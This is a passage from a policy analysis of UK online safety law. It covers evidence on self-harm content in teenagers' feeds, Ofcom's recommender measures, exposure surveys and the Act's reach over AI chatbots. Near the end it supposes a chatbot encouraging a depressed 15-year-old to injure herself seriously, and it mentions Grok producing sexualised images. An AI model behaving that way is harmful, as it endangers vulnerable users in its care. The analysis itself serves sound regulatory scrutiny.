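Adjusting for depression can also lead a study to underestimate the harm. If self-harm content makes a teenager more depressed and the depression leads to self-harm, comparing only equally depressed teenagers leaves out that part of the harm.

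### Imitation, support and the limits of asking people

The most direct evidence of harm comes from people who say self-harm content affected what they did. In *Experiences of Social Media Platforms' Policies and Restrictions Related to Self-Harm Content*, a survey of about 5,280 people, roughly three-quarters of those with a history of self-harm said that seeing such content led them to harm themselves more severely. A similar share said they had copied what they saw or done something very like it.

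About 95% of the respondents had self-harmed, so these figures don't describe the average teenager. People may also be wrong about why they did something. Still, imitation is harder to explain by reverse causation than low mood is, because distress may lead someone to a post but doesn't explain why they then do what the post showed.

Imitation also happens offline. *Relationship of Social and Behavioral Characteristics to Suicidality in Community Adolescents* surveyed 906 pupils in Korea who had recently self-harmed and found that 44% had friends who also self-harmed. Researchers who don't account for friends could wrongly attribute self-harm that spread among classmates to a feed.

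*How do Australian social media users experience self-harm and suicide-related content?* surveyed a broader sample of 3,549 people. Just over half had seen such content. Most of them said it worsened their mood, and a minority said they had self-harmed as a result. The odds of reporting self-harm as a result were about four times as high for young people as for adults. This ratio compares age groups and does not measure the effect of seeing the content.

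Many of the Australians, especially the younger ones, also used social media to look for support. In its introduction, *Visual content and thematic analyses of images shared on social media* describes peer support and help with recovery as important benefits, perhaps particularly for marginalised groups. In the survey where most respondents had self-harmed, only 1.5% said the content improved their mood, but 53% said its effect depended on how they felt at the time. A post can therefore help someone at one time and hurt them at another, and an average across everyone may hide both effects.

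Studies that follow people over time can at least establish whether exposure or self-harm came first. Mitchell, Gewirtz-Meydan and Banyard (2026), in *Trajectories of Persistent Exposure to Self-Harm–Encouraging Websites and Subsequent Mental Health Outcomes*, note that most research captures only a single moment. One exception is a 2019 study in which Florian Arendt and colleagues questioned young adults twice, a month apart. Seeing self-harm on Instagram at the start predicted self-harm later. That order makes reverse causation less likely but doesn't exclude it, because someone already getting worse might see more such content first and self-harm afterwards. About a third said they had done the same or something similar after seeing self-harm on Instagram, according to the Molly Rose Foundation.

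Two systematic reviews found harmful effects from viewing or sharing self-harm images. The Molly Rose Foundation, a charity, cites one of them as finding that harm currently outweighs any protective effects, but accepts that researchers still need to establish how strong any causal link is. The charity is less careful when it writes that technology "plays a role" in 24% of suicides among people aged 10 to 19. The underlying research recorded suicide-related internet use before those deaths. Some of that use may have contributed to the deaths, and some may have been a sign of an existing crisis.

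### How far the evidence goes

Self-harm content probably contributes to self-harm in some vulnerable people. Reports of imitation, the Arendt study and the Russell inquest all support this, and their weaknesses differ. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how many children this affects, or of how much self-harm would decrease if feeds stopped recommending the material.

The evidence is much weaker for teenagers in general. *What can we learn from Australia's social media ban for teens?* (Nowak, 2026) describes a lack of clear evidence that social media apps harm most adolescents. Meta notes that the share of Americans aged 12 to 17 with serious suicidal thoughts fell from nearly 13% in 2021 to 10% in 2024, while social media use rose or held steady. That counts against the idea that more social media always means more suicidal teenagers. But we can learn little from a national average about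 a small group with unusually dark feeds, because their experience would barely change it.

Cumulative harm is the least tested part of the case. The Act recognises it where a child repeatedly encounters harmful content or, as Ofcom explains, encounters it alongside other material that raises the risk. The audits and TikTok's internal review show that feeds can deliver depressive videos in large numbers. Seeing hundreds of them could plausibly do more damage than seeing one, by keeping someone's attention on painful thoughts or making despair seem normal. To test this properly, researchers would need to compare similar people who saw similar posts, some in concentrated bursts and others spread out, but none of the studies described here did that.

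Researchers could randomly assign some users to a safer feed and compare them with everyone else, since it would be unethical to assign children to a feed full of self-harm content. TikTok's experiment had nearly this design. *Senators demand answers from TikTok About 'depraved' experiment* (Carville, 2026) reported that the company left about 15 million people without the safeguard and wanted to measure the effect on daily use. TikTok's records could also show how far the safeguard reduced exposure to depressive videos, and perhaps whether fewer users who had it went on to search for or post about self-harm. Senators Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal wrote to TikTok asking for the complete results, including any differences between the two groups (US Senate, 2026).

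## What do the UK codes require of recommender systems?

TikTok decided for itself whether to break up clusters of depressive videos and which users would get the safeguard. Companies have less freedom over children's feeds in Britain, where the Online Safety Act gives them duties and Ofcom's codes recommend ways to meet them. A company can use other measures if it can show that they work as well.

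### How a duty in the Act reaches a feed

Section 12 of the Act covers services that children are likely to use. Their providers must run proportionate systems designed to prevent children of any age from encountering primary priority content, and to protect children in at-risk age groups from other harmful content. They must also manage the risks their service poses to children. Section 10 sets similar duties for illegal content, and those duties protect adults too.

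Ofcom fills in the detail in stages, because none of this specifies what an engineer should change in a ranking model. It collects evidence in a Register of Risks about how each harm arises online, then condenses this into Risk Profiles, which list the service features most strongly linked to each harm. According to Ofcom's *Illegal Harms updates* (2026), providers must take account of the relevant profile when they assess their service. The provider then rates its risk for each kind of harm. This rating, often combined with the size of the service, determines which code measures apply.

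Ofcom needs these thresholds because the Act covers far more than large social networks. The legal blogger Graham Smith, in *Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?* (2026), cites a government estimate of 100,000 providers worldwide. Of the 25,000 in the UK, 80% would be businesses with fewer than ten employees.

Section 49 of the Act treats a provider that follows the relevant measures as having complied with the corresponding duties, a protection known as a safe harbour. A provider that prefers its own method must be able to demonstrate what a UK government memorandum calls "equivalent effectiveness". It must also record how its method meets the duty and how it has considered users' privacy and freedom of expression. Most companies will probably find it easier to follow the code, though they have to do the risk assessment either way.

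### Three measures for children's feeds

Ofcom called recommender systems children's "main pathway to harm online" in its May 2024 draft, *What should services do to mitigate risks*. The final code, the *Protection of Children Code of Practice for user-to-user services*, came into force on 25 July 2025 and contains three measures on recommender systems, numbered E1 to E3. They apply to services that children are likely to access, if a part open to children has a recommender system.

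E1 applies to services at medium or high risk of primary priority content, which includes suicide and self-harm content. The provider should keep a post out of children's feeds if available information indicates that it might be this kind of content, without waiting for a moderator to confirm it. The provider works out what relevant information it has, which might include user reports, hashtags or a classifier's score. It then designs the recommender system to use that information and makes sure the system excludes the posts. If a moderator reviews a post and decides it is not primary priority content, E1 no longer applies to it.

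Acting on suspicion matters because a popular video can reach many children before anyone reviews it. In *Online platforms can expect focus on algorithms under UK child safety codes*, Figueiredo (2025) described the tighter recommender measures as a major change from the draft because platforms would have to look beyond content already flagged as harmful.

The disadvantage is that platforms will hold back many harmless posts. Suppose (with invented numbers) that 10,000 of a million new posts are primary priority content, and that a classifier catches 90% of those but also flags 5% of the rest. The platform would exclude 58,500 posts from feeds, of which 49,500, or 85%, were not primary priority content. Some of these harmless posts would be the recovery posts that Ofcom wants children to be able to find. Exclusion is milder than deletion, because the post stays on the service and a moderator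 can clear it.

E1 can also miss harmful posts. Ofcom does not recommend any specific detection technology for E1, so providers act on whatever information they have. If that information doesn't indicate that a post written in code words is about self-harm, a provider can follow E1 and still recommend the post to a child.

E2 covers less severe material: priority content other than bullying, and any kind of non-designated content the provider has identified as a risk on its service. The provider can exclude suspected posts or give them "a low degree of prominence". It should consider the risks to different age groups, so it might exclude a type of post for 13-year-olds and only demote it for 17-year-olds.

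E2 sets no figure for how much to demote content, although the amount matters a great deal. In the toy feed described earlier, depressive posts would still grow from 5% to 21% in four rounds if the platform halved the weight it gave them. Cutting the weight to a third would keep them at 5%, because the user is three times as likely to engage with them as with other posts.

E2 may not cover depressive posts. They are non-designated content, so E2 applies to them only if the provider's own risk assessment has identified them as a risk, a condition that comes from section 13 of the Act. In October 2026, Ofcom recommended making depression content a named category of priority content. This would remove the condition, though the service would still need to be at medium or high risk.

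Under E3, children should be able to give negative feedback on a recommended post without other users seeing it. The system should then remove that post from the child's feed and make similar ones less likely to appear. This feedback is a clearer signal than a hostile comment. But E3 helps least when a child feels drawn to the material, because the child has to ask for it to stop. The measure applies only to large services (those with more than 7 million monthly UK users) that are at medium or high risk of at least two kinds of harmful content other than bullying.

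All three measures deal with individual posts or types of post. None limits how many sad videos a child receives in a row, which was the purpose of TikTok's withheld safeguard. This is partly because section 13 of the Act restricts the duty to keep harmful content away from children to content that is risky because of its nature, not because of how it spreads. The separate duty to manage risks to children has no such restriction, so Ofcom could probably recommend a limit on volume.

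### Why these measures depend on age checks

The three measures protect every UK user except those the service has established are adults through highly effective age assurance, Ofcom's standard for reliable age checks. Adults who have not been checked therefore get the same filtered feed as children, and in practice the checks mainly release adults from the restrictions.

Two further measures, B6 and B7, set out when a service should carry out these checks because of its feeds. B6 applies if the service allows primary priority content, is at medium or high risk of it and has a recommender system that children can access. B7 applies under the same conditions to the content covered by E2. A service that bans all such material can filter everyone's feed instead, if it can take down what it finds. This gives companies a reason to ban self-harm content outright, since they may then avoid checking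 millions of adults.

If a service's age check wrongly classes a 15-year-old as an adult, the child loses the protection of all three measures.

### Encouraging self-harm becomes a priority offence

The illegal content rules protect users of every age but apply to far fewer posts. Encouraging or assisting serious self-harm is an offence under section 184 of the Act. Until December 2025 it was a non-priority offence, so providers mainly had to remove such content once they knew about it. The government then made it a priority offence, which meant providers also had to assess the risk of this offence specifically, try to prevent users from encountering the content and minimise how long it stayed up.

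In June 2026 Ofcom decided to combine this offence with encouraging or assisting suicide as one kind of illegal harm. There are now 18 kinds, covering more than 130 priority offences. Providers must consider the evidence on both suicide and self-harm but give them a single overall risk level. Ofcom extended its existing suicide measures to self-harm instead of writing new ones, although the changes to the code still had to go through Parliament. Providers also had to update their risk assessments because Ofcom had made a significant change to the Risk Profiles.

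A single rating for suicide and self-harm is simpler but can hide which is the bigger problem on a service. It also affects how many risks a service is counted as having. Under Ofcom's *Summary of our decisions*, services at risk of several kinds of illegal harm face more measures than those at risk of one. Suicide and self-harm now count as one kind of illegal harm, but they still count as two kinds of harm under the children's code, where a large service at risk of both would therefore meet E3's risk threshold.

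The change in the law directly affects few posts, because most self-harm-related content does not amount to the offence, as Ofcom acknowledges.

### Feeds under the illegal content code

Large platforms commonly test feed changes on a sample of users before releasing them to everyone. Ofcom's *Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* (2026) include a measure, also numbered E1, on the safety metrics that providers should collect during these tests. If a new ranking model increased viewing time by 3% but doubled the number of reports about illegal suicide content, a company that measured only viewing time would call the test a success.

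The measure applies to services that already run such tests, so it does not require other services to start them. It also concerns illegal content, so a change that filled teenagers' feeds with lawful but depressing videos might not affect the metrics.

In June 2025 Ofcom proposed going further by holding back posts that might be illegal until someone had checked them. The law firm Bates Wells described the proposal as keeping illegal content out of all users' suggested feeds, not only children's. The measure would have covered suicide and self-harm, among other harms.

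Ofcom's final decision, announced on 16 November 2026 in *Online Safety*, was narrower than its proposal. It says that certain providers should remove illegal content from *children's* recommender feeds. The measures still involve acting before a post is confirmed as illegal. In *Updates to Ofcom’s Online Safety Codes of Practice* (2026), the online safety minister, Ian Murray, told Parliament that they would protect children from suspected illegal content "while it is assessed". If neither House objects during a 40-day scrutiny period, Ofcom can issue the amended codes, which take effect 21 days later, in mid-January 2027 at the earliest.

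The new measure probably adds little for self-harm content. A post that might illegally encourage self-harm would nearly always look like primary priority content too, and the children's code already keeps suspected primary priority content out of children's feeds. The original proposal could have made more difference to vulnerable adults, whom the final version leaves out.

Ofcom had also proposed automated tools to detect illegal suicide content. Its November announcement recommends automated detection of child sexual abuse images and terrorist material but does not mention suicide content. Ofcom plans to consult in spring 2027 on using the technology for a broader range of harms.

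### Following one post through the system

In a hypothetical video, a 19-year-old talks about her history of self-harm. She gives no methods, but she describes self-harm as a comfort and doubts that people like her recover. She adds a tag often used on self-harm posts. The platform is large and bans self-harm content. It has rated itself at high risk of such content and identified depressive content as a risk to children.

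1. The tag and two user reports indicate that the video may be primary priority content. The recommender system leaves it out of the feeds of everyone except confirmed adults.
2. A moderator considers whether the video is illegal. This would require reasonable grounds to infer that she meant to encourage serious self-harm, which seems unlikely when she is talking about herself.
3. The moderator then considers whether it is primary priority content. Intent no longer matters, and presenting self-harm as a comfort might romanticise it. Sensible moderators could disagree.
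4. The platform acts on the moderator's decision.

| Moderator's decision | Children's feeds | Confirmed adults' feeds |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal | Removed from the platform | Removed from the platform |
| Primary priority content | Removed, because the platform bans it | Removed, because the platform bans it |
| Depressive content | Excluded or given low prominence | Can stay |
| Genuine account of recovery | Can return | Can stay |

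A child may have seen the video before step 1, or may find it outside the feed. If the child reports it, the platform should quickly point them to suitable support. If it came through the feed, the child can also use the negative feedback feature.

### Penalties

Ofcom can fine a provider up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In serious cases it can ask a court to order payment and advertising companies to withdraw their services, or internet providers to block access. Senior managers can be prosecuted over failures to answer Ofcom's information requests. These penalties are for breaking the law, so Ofcom cannot fine a company simply for departing from a code.

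Several fines reported in early 2026 were far below the maximum, and none concerned a feed. Global Dating Insights reported fines of £1.35 million for 8579 LLC and £800,000 for Kick Online Entertainment, both for inadequate age checks on adult services. Ofcom's *Online safety industry bulletin March 2026* recorded a £20,000 fine for a file-sharing service that did not comply with two information requests. Ofcom had also provisionally found that a suicide forum was breaching its duties on illegal content.

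Ofcom's first step with the largest feeds was to issue legally binding information requests about their recommender systems and ask the companies to explain by the end of April how they would make their feeds safe. In May, Ofcom (2026) said it was stepping up its scrutiny of TikTok and YouTube because neither had done so. Both maintained that their feeds were already safe for children, according to LBC. In August, Ofcom's online safety director reminded companies that the government's plan to ban under-16s from social media has not suspended any of these duties (Griffiths, *Safety duties remain in force and Ofcom expects full compliance*, 2026).

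### Does the safe harbour reward the wrong thing?

A provider can follow every relevant measure and still run a feed that harms children. The safe harbour would then protect the provider, even if an independent test found harmful posts in a teenager's feed, because such a test does not show whether the provider had information indicating that the posts were harmful. Companies therefore have a stronger legal incentive to carry out the listed measures than to look for problems those measures don't cover.

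The children's rights charity 5Rights raised this concern before Ofcom had finished the code. It argued in *Enforcing the Online Safety Act for children* that "tick-box" solutions were insufficient and that Ofcom should focus on measurable outcomes. It later welcomed the final code as a baseline, but urged Ofcom in *UK’s regulator Ofcom launches the country’s first Children’s Online Safety Code* to look beyond harmful content.

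Some of the people who shaped the Act are also dissatisfied. Jeremy Wright, a former culture secretary, told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, in *The Online Safety Act* (2026), that any list of dos and don'ts for platforms is out of date almost as soon as it is written. This, he explained, is why the Act relies on general duties. He still supports that approach, but the codes turn the duties back into something close to a list. Lorna Woods, a law professor who helped develop the approach, observed that Ofcom had concentrated on takedown systems and age checks, which the Act specifically mentions.

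Damian Collins, who chaired Parliament's scrutiny of the draft bill, thinks Ofcom reads the Act too narrowly. He says Ofcom denies that platforms must proactively scan for illegal content, but he believes the duty to prevent access to such content requires platforms to look for it. The disagreement also matters for self-harm posts, because measures that depend on suspicion work only if something first leads the platform to suspect a post.

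The list is detailed for good reason. Smith points out that Schedule 4 of the Act requires code measures to be clear and detailed enough for providers to know what they involve. He also argues that users need predictable rules, because platforms restrict users' speech to comply. A vague instruction to reduce harm could lead a cautious company to delete every post that mentions self-harm, including posts that help people.

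In written evidence that Smith quotes, Ofcom mostly addresses the related complaint that it moves too slowly. It says that it must consult, gather robust evidence, take account of human rights law and let companies respond to its decisions. It also promises to work faster while focusing "relentlessly on better outcomes for users". This explains why the list takes so long to change, but not why following it should be enough.

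Some less noticed measures in the children's code give a better answer, though they rely on each company to check itself. Boards of large services should review each year what risk remains after they have applied the code. Large services with several risks should also have an independent internal function to check that their safeguards work. Services that are large or have several risks should track evidence of new harms, including any from a coroner's investigation into a child's death.

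The criticism is less justified for the measure on suspected primary priority content, because a provider does not meet it if its feed keeps recommending posts that the provider has reason to suspect from its own information. Ofcom could strengthen the measure by also recommending a minimum standard of detection, so that providers with poor tools would have to find more of this content before claiming the safe harbour.

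## Have the UK rules reduced what children see?

Following Ofcom's code does not guarantee a safe feed, so the rules need a separate test of whether children now see less of this material. Ofcom and the Molly Rose Foundation each surveyed children before and after the child safety duties took effect on 25 July 2025. Neither found a clear fall in the share of children who see it.

### Ofcom's two surveys

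Ofcom's *Children's Online Experiences* (2026) compares two surveys from its Children's Online Safety Tracker, which recruits children through parents who belong to online survey panels. Children aged 11 to 17 read a list of 18 to 20 kinds of harmful content and picked out any they had seen or heard in the past four weeks. In March and April 2025, 1,396 children answered, and in November and December, 1,625 gave comparable answers.

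| In the past four weeks, share of children who saw… | Before the duties | After |
|---|---|---|
| any harmful content on the list | 70% | 73% |
| any primary priority content | 30% | 31% |
| bullying content | 58% | 62% |
| suicide content (age 12 and over) | 6% | 6% |
| self-harm content (age 12 and over) | 11% | 11% or 14% |
| something inappropriate that upset them | 29% | 24% |

The rises in the first two rows could easily be chance. According to the survey's technical report, Ofcom's *Children's Online Safety Tracker (COST) Wave 2*, a figure near 30% or 70% has to move by about 3.5 points to be statistically significant. With that margin, the change in the share of children seeing primary priority content was probably between a fall of 2.5 points and a rise of 4.5, so a large improvement is also unlikely.

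The self-harm row has two figures because Ofcom gives 11% in its main text and 14% in a footnote. The 11% figure would mean no change, while 14% would mean a rise of borderline statistical significance.

The bottom row is more encouraging. Ofcom suggests that the worst content may have become rarer, but warns that children may not accurately remember what they saw or how it made them feel. However, the share of children who said they were always or mostly happy that what they saw suited their age fell from 81% to 74%.

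The 73% figure is a poor test of the measures that filter children's feeds, because its most common item is bullying, which those measures don't cover. The 31% figure is a better test, but still a rough one. Its largest part is eating disorder content, which 23% of children said they had seen. Ofcom's wording for that category includes posts showing extreme exercise, some of which the law probably allows platforms to recommend.

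Results also differed between platforms. Among children who had seen primary priority content, the share who saw it on TikTok rose from 35% to 42%, while the share fell from 32% to 25% on YouTube and from 30% to 23% on Facebook. Among all children surveyed, the TikTok share rose less, from about 10.5% to 13%. Greater popularity probably doesn't explain all of TikTok's rise, because the proportion of its young users who encountered harmful content there also increased. All three companies were under the same law, so something other than the law must explain the difference.

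Ofcom also asked each child who had seen harmful content how they came across one example. Scrolling through a personal feed was the most common answer both times, at 37% and then 35%. The share who came across it in comments rose from 14% to 21%, while the share who had searched for it fell from 3% to 1%.

### The school surveys

The Molly Rose Foundation's *Children's exposure to suicide, self-harm, and eating disorder content on social media* (2026) covers a narrower range of material in more detail. In April and May 2026, a research company working for the charity surveyed 1,825 pupils aged 13 to 17 in 21 schools, repeating a survey from summer 2025. It found that 34% had seen what the charity calls high-risk content about suicide, self-harm, depression or eating disorders on six large platforms in the previous week. The 2025 figure was 37%, but the charity reports that the change is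 not statistically significant.

Three of the eight kinds of high-risk content became slightly less common, including content that shows self-harm, which 11% of pupils had seen. The figure for pupils with low wellbeing was 57%. The Independent had reported 68% for the 2025 survey, so if the charity defined low wellbeing the same way both times, the most vulnerable group may have seen a real improvement. The charity's summary does not mention this and instead stresses that almost half of girls had seen high-risk content, only two percentage points fewer than before the duties took effect.

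For each of the four subjects, around six in ten of the pupils who had seen potentially harmful content had seen it in a feed of suggested posts, more than twice the share who had seen it in comments. Three-quarters of the pupils who had seen high-risk content had seen it on TikTok, compared with 23% on Instagram.

Pupils answering in a classroom don't have a parent watching, which is an advantage over Ofcom's method. But the researchers chose schools to cover a range of types, not at random, and pupils in the same class tend to be alike, so the results are less precise than the sample size suggests. The two organisations reached much the same answer by different methods, which makes it more believable. Research by the charity Internet Matters, summarised in ESCB's *Online Safety Act Report 2026* (2026), also found that families had noticed more safety features and age checks, but that children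 were still seeing harmful content.

### The October 2026 report

Section 63 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* requires Ofcom to review how common content harmful to children is and how badly it harms them, and to report at least every three years. The first report was due by 26 October 2026, according to Ofcom's *Call for evidence* (2026). Ofcom published its *Report on content harmful to children* (2026) on 22 October.

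Ofcom found no significant change in the share of children who encountered harmful content during the first nine months of the duties, according to EconoTimes' *Ofcom Finds No Significant Change in UK Children's Exposure to Harmful Content* (2026). It also found no new evidence that the effects on children had become more or less severe. Feeds were again a common route to several kinds of content, but Ofcom did not conclude that they explained the lack of significant change.

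Ofcom recommended making depression content and body stigma content named categories of priority content. In the late 2025 survey, 24% of children had seen depressive content and 41% body stigma content. Ofcom had not asked about either before the duties began, so its tracker has no earlier figure for the kind of post that filled the test accounts' feeds.

William (2026) reported that the number of children suffering harm had not "significantly" changed. The article's headline, *Online safety laws has so far not helped protect children in UK*, goes further than that finding, because exposure might have risen without the law.

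### Why has exposure not fallen?

The simplest explanation is that it is too early to judge. Lorna Woods told the Lords Communications and Digital Committee in November 2026 that the system was hard to judge because the codes had arrived late and enforcement was only beginning. This explanation was convincing for the first before-and-after survey, four months after the duties took effect. It is less convincing after nine months, because a platform can change its ranking model in days and the companies had the final code three months before they had to comply. Some had also introduced protections earlier, such as Instagram's Teen Accounts, so the "before" surveys may already include part of the improvement.

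A second possibility is that exposure has fallen in a way the surveys can't detect. Ofcom counts children who saw something at least once, and acknowledges that it does not separate a single encounter from persistent exposure. For example, 30 in every 100 children might see primary priority content in a month, with 20 of them seeing two posts each and 10 seeing 50 each, for a total of 540 posts. If a new safeguard limited the heaviest viewers to five posts each, the total would fall by 83% to 90, but the survey result would still be 30%.

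The hypothetical safeguard would have dealt with the "binge periods" that the coroner described in Molly Russell's case, but Ofcom's headline figure would not have shown the improvement. Nor would it show a large rise in how often exposed children see such content. The Molly Rose Foundation does ask about frequency. Of the pupils who had seen content encouraging suicide, 22% had seen it ten or more times in a week on a single platform. That is only about 20 of the 1,825 pupils, so even a survey of this size provides little evidence about how the most exposed children's feeds are changing.

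Nobody knows what children would have seen without the rules, because the duties applied to the whole country on the same day. Jeremy Wright, the former culture secretary, told the peers that online harms keep multiplying, so unchanged exposure might mean that the Act is preventing a rise. He could be right, but the same argument could be used to defend the Act after almost any result. Ofcom could have tested it by running the same questionnaire in a similar country without such rules. Within Britain, the closest comparison is between TikTok and YouTube, and it shows only that what children report can change by several points in a few months.

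The most heated disagreement is over whether the measures are too weak or the companies are ignoring them. Ofcom mainly blames the companies. Its chief executive, Melanie Dawes, said in STV News' *Some big tech 'still failing to take action on children's safety'* (2026) that they were still failing to make their feeds safer "despite overwhelming evidence of harm". TikTok called it "very disappointing" that Ofcom had not acknowledged its safety features, and cited its ban on direct messages for under-16s, private accounts for teenagers and improved age checks. Only the age checks have much to do with what TikTok's feed recommends. Both TikTok and YouTube maintained that their feeds were already safe for children.

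The Molly Rose Foundation blames Ofcom as well, for "profound failings" in how it has implemented and enforced the Act. Wright also thinks the Act allows Ofcom to do more than it has been willing to. The foundation wants the government to restrict personalised recommender systems unless platforms meet strict safety conditions. It opposes a ban on under-16s like Australia's, arguing that many children would stay on platforms that were no safer.

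The surveys don't show which companies follow the code, so they can't settle whether the measure is too weak or poorly enforced. If TikTok already keeps every post it has reason to suspect out of children's feeds, the measure is too weak, because 13% of children still see primary priority content there. If TikTok isn't doing that, the problem is enforcement. Ofcom apparently couldn't yet tell which was true in May 2026, almost ten months after the duties took effect, as it was still examining further details it had requested from Meta, TikTok and YouTube on how they detect harmful content and keep it from children.

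### Enforcement over suicide and self-harm

Ofcom's best-known case on this subject concerns a suicide forum, which by March 2026 it had provisionally found in breach of its duties on illegal content. The Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *The work of Ofcom* (2026) records that Ofcom's chair, Ian Cheshire, told MPs in October that the regulator had reached the limits of the Act in dealing with the forum and might ask the government for more powers. Such a forum can be extremely dangerous to the people who find it, but blocking it in Britain would barely change the survey results, because most children who see self-harm content see it on large platforms.

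Ofcom has relied mostly on requests and warnings with those platforms. It asked 11 platforms to revisit their risk assessments, according to the Molly Rose Foundation's *Risk assessments policy briefing* (2025). The charity wrote that Ofcom seemed "unable or unwilling to grasp the threat posed by suicide offences". In May 2026 Ofcom said it would take enforcement action, possibly including fines, if it found services breaking the law.

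The changes Ofcom did win that month dealt mostly with grooming. Snapchat agreed to stop adult strangers contacting children by default, Roblox to let parents switch off direct chat for under-16s, and Meta to use AI to detect sexualised conversations. These changes may well protect children, but there is little reason to expect them to reduce the amount of self-harm content in a feed.

Cheshire told the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee that Ofcom had done "a great job on porn" but had been busy writing codes in other areas, so the public had seen less enforcement there. He added that Ofcom could not measure a company's response, or enforce anything, until it had a code. This explains why the codes came first, but it also means that the companies with the largest feeds went more than a year under the children's code with little sign of a penalty for what those feeds recommended.

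### Nobody said how far exposure should fall

Cheshire's point about needing a code first applies to compliance, but Ofcom could and did measure exposure before the children's code took effect. According to Ofcom's *Children's experiences of using online services* (2026), it published those first results only on 4 December 2025, more than four months after the duties began. On the same day, in *Online Safety in 2025* (2025), Ofcom described how companies had responded to the rules and told them to move from first compliance steps to "measurable" improvement. In May 2026, it published the comparison of exposure before and after the duties began.

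Signs of compliance are easier to find. Among children with social media profiles, the share who had encountered an age check stronger than stating their own age rose from 10% to 22% between July 2025 and January 2026, according to Ofcom. A regulator that tracked only age checks would have concluded that the rules were working well.

Neither the Act nor the children's code sets a numerical target or a deadline for reducing exposure. The duty to *prevent* children from encountering primary priority content implies a target close to zero. But the duty concerns the design of systems, so a survey result of 31% does not prove that any company broke the law. Without an agreed target, Ofcom can claim support from the fall in upsetting content, and campaigners can claim it from the total, which has stayed level.

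Later rules will face the same problem unless, before the duties start, somebody chooses a measure, takes a baseline and decides how large a fall would count as success. Surveys alone would be a weak basis for a target because they don't measure how many harmful posts reach children's feeds. Platforms' records could provide that number, but a company could lower it by looking less hard for harmful posts, so someone independent would have to check a sample. Cheshire told MPs in October that Ofcom needed to share some metrics and wanted to return to discuss them.

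There is still time to measure a baseline for chatbots before new duties arrive. Ofcom made a very small start in late 2025 by testing its questions on 190 primary school pupils. None of the pupils who had seen harmful content said they were using an AI tool at the time, although they could give that answer.

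## Which AI chatbots does UK law cover?

New duties are necessary because Parliament wrote the Online Safety Act around social networks and search engines, and the Act has no category for chatbots. It covers a chatbot only if the chatbot also works like a service the Act regulates. Ofcom says this can happen if the chatbot lets people share content with each other, searches more than one website or database, or produces pornographic images, video or audio. A chatbot that does none of these things is outside the Act, regardless of how many children use it.

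Those criteria determine which services have duties. Whether the duties reach a particular reply is a separate question, and a harder one.

### Five kinds of chatbot

Ofcom has already had to deal with a chatbot inside a social network. X offers Grok, a chatbot made by its sister company xAI, and users can ask it for images in public threads. Under section 55 of the *Online Safety Act 2023*, content is user-generated if a user generates, uploads or shares it and another user may encounter it. A bot can count as a user, but not if the service's provider controls it, which probably rules out Grok on X. However, the section attributes content made with an automated tool to the user who makes it. Someone who gets Grok to produce an image in a public thread has therefore probably created user-generated content, which X has duties about. If the same person requests the image privately and doesn't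 share it, no other user can encounter it, so X probably has no such duties.

In January 2026 Ofcom opened an investigation into X over sexualised images made with Grok, which xAI also offers as a separate service. Rei-Anderson (2026), in *Grokking the Online Safety Act*, recounts that in early February Ofcom kept investigating X but decided not to investigate xAI over the images. At the end of that month, Ofcom was still looking at whether xAI's age checks were good enough for a service that allows pornography. The law treated the two services differently even though the same model could produce the same image on both.

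A chatbot that searches the web can count as a search service, which the *Online Safety Act 2023* defines as one that is or includes a search engine. This brings in ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity. But the duties apply to what users may encounter in search results, and Rei-Anderson argues that they do not extend to text the model writes itself. He is not sure that they cover the pages a chatbot finds either, because the Act refers to "a search request made by the user" and the chatbot may have started the search itself. The duties could therefore miss the conversations that matter most here, since a chatbot may answer somebody who says they feel hopeless without searching for anything.

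The third kind lets users create characters and share them, as Character.AI does. Ofcom told companies in November 2024 that such sites are user-to-user services and that anything the characters produce is user-generated content. Its letter also listed requirements for regulated services, including risk assessments, easy ways to report content and a named person accountable for compliance. Rei-Anderson accepts that these sites are user-to-user services but questions whether everything the characters produce is user-generated content, since another user cannot encounter a reply in a private chat. His reading seems closer to the wording of section 55. Other users can see a character's published description, so the Act would probably cover a character openly advertised as encouraging self-harm, but not necessarily what an innocent-looking character writes to one child.

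Providers of chatbots that can produce pornography have a narrower duty, essentially to keep children out with highly effective age checks. SCL's *Ofcom investigates AI companion chatbot service* (2026) reported in January that Ofcom was investigating whether Novi, a companion chatbot company, had complied. Novi's service had nearly 6.5 million monthly users worldwide in late 2025, including between 100,000 and 300,000 in the UK. If Ofcom finds a failure, it will issue a provisional decision, and Novi can respond. Good age checks might keep children off such a service altogether, but Novi could meet this duty even if its characters responded dangerously to a suicidal adult.

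| Type of chatbot | Does the Act cover the service? | Does it cover a private reply about self-harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Inside a social network | Yes | Doubtful, unless the user shares it |
| Searches the web | Yes | Possibly the pages it finds; doubtful for text it writes |
| Users create and share characters | Yes | Ofcom's letter implies yes; Rei-Anderson disagrees |
| Can produce pornographic images, video or audio | Yes, mainly for age checks | No, unless another row applies |
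| Standalone | No | No |

Judging by the right-hand column, the gap seems wider than politicians usually describe. In *The applicability of the Online Safety Act to generative AI*, the law firm Taylor Wessing also questions whether the output of a chatbot controlled by the provider triggers the safety duties at all. Bringing all standalone chatbots into the Act as regulated services could still leave most of their replies outside it, unless the government also changed the rule about user-generated content.

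### Whose intention counts?

Even if the law covered every chatbot reply, a reply would be illegal content only if it amounted to an offence, and the offence of encouraging serious self-harm depends on someone's intent. The *Online Safety Act 2023* partly addresses this problem. Under section 59, content from a bot can be illegal, and section 192, in *Part 11 Supplementary and general*, sets out how a provider should judge whether it is. The provider needs reasonable grounds to infer every element of the offence, including the mental element. For a bot's output, the provider applies this test to the person who actually controls the bot, if it knows who that is, or otherwise to the person "who may be assumed to control the bot".

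This works well for the bots that Parliament probably had in mind, such as a spam account programmed to post abuse. The programmer chose the words, or at least the purpose. It works much less well for a language model. Suppose a depressed 15-year-old has talked to a chatbot for several weeks, and it encourages her to seriously injure herself. At least three people or companies might control the bot.

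- The company that runs the chatbot is the obvious candidate, but it has probably trained the model to avoid such replies. It may have been careless, even reckless, and section 184 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* requires intention.
- The girl's own messages steered the conversation. But the offence is about encouraging *another* person, so her intentions towards herself cannot make the reply illegal.
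- If another user created the character, that user may have wanted it to encourage self-harm. The offence could then apply, because the creator need not have a particular victim in mind, and it doesn't matter who composed the words.

The Act therefore deals best with a malicious creator. If nobody wanted the harmful reply, which is probably more common, the reply may not count as illegal content, however dangerous it is.

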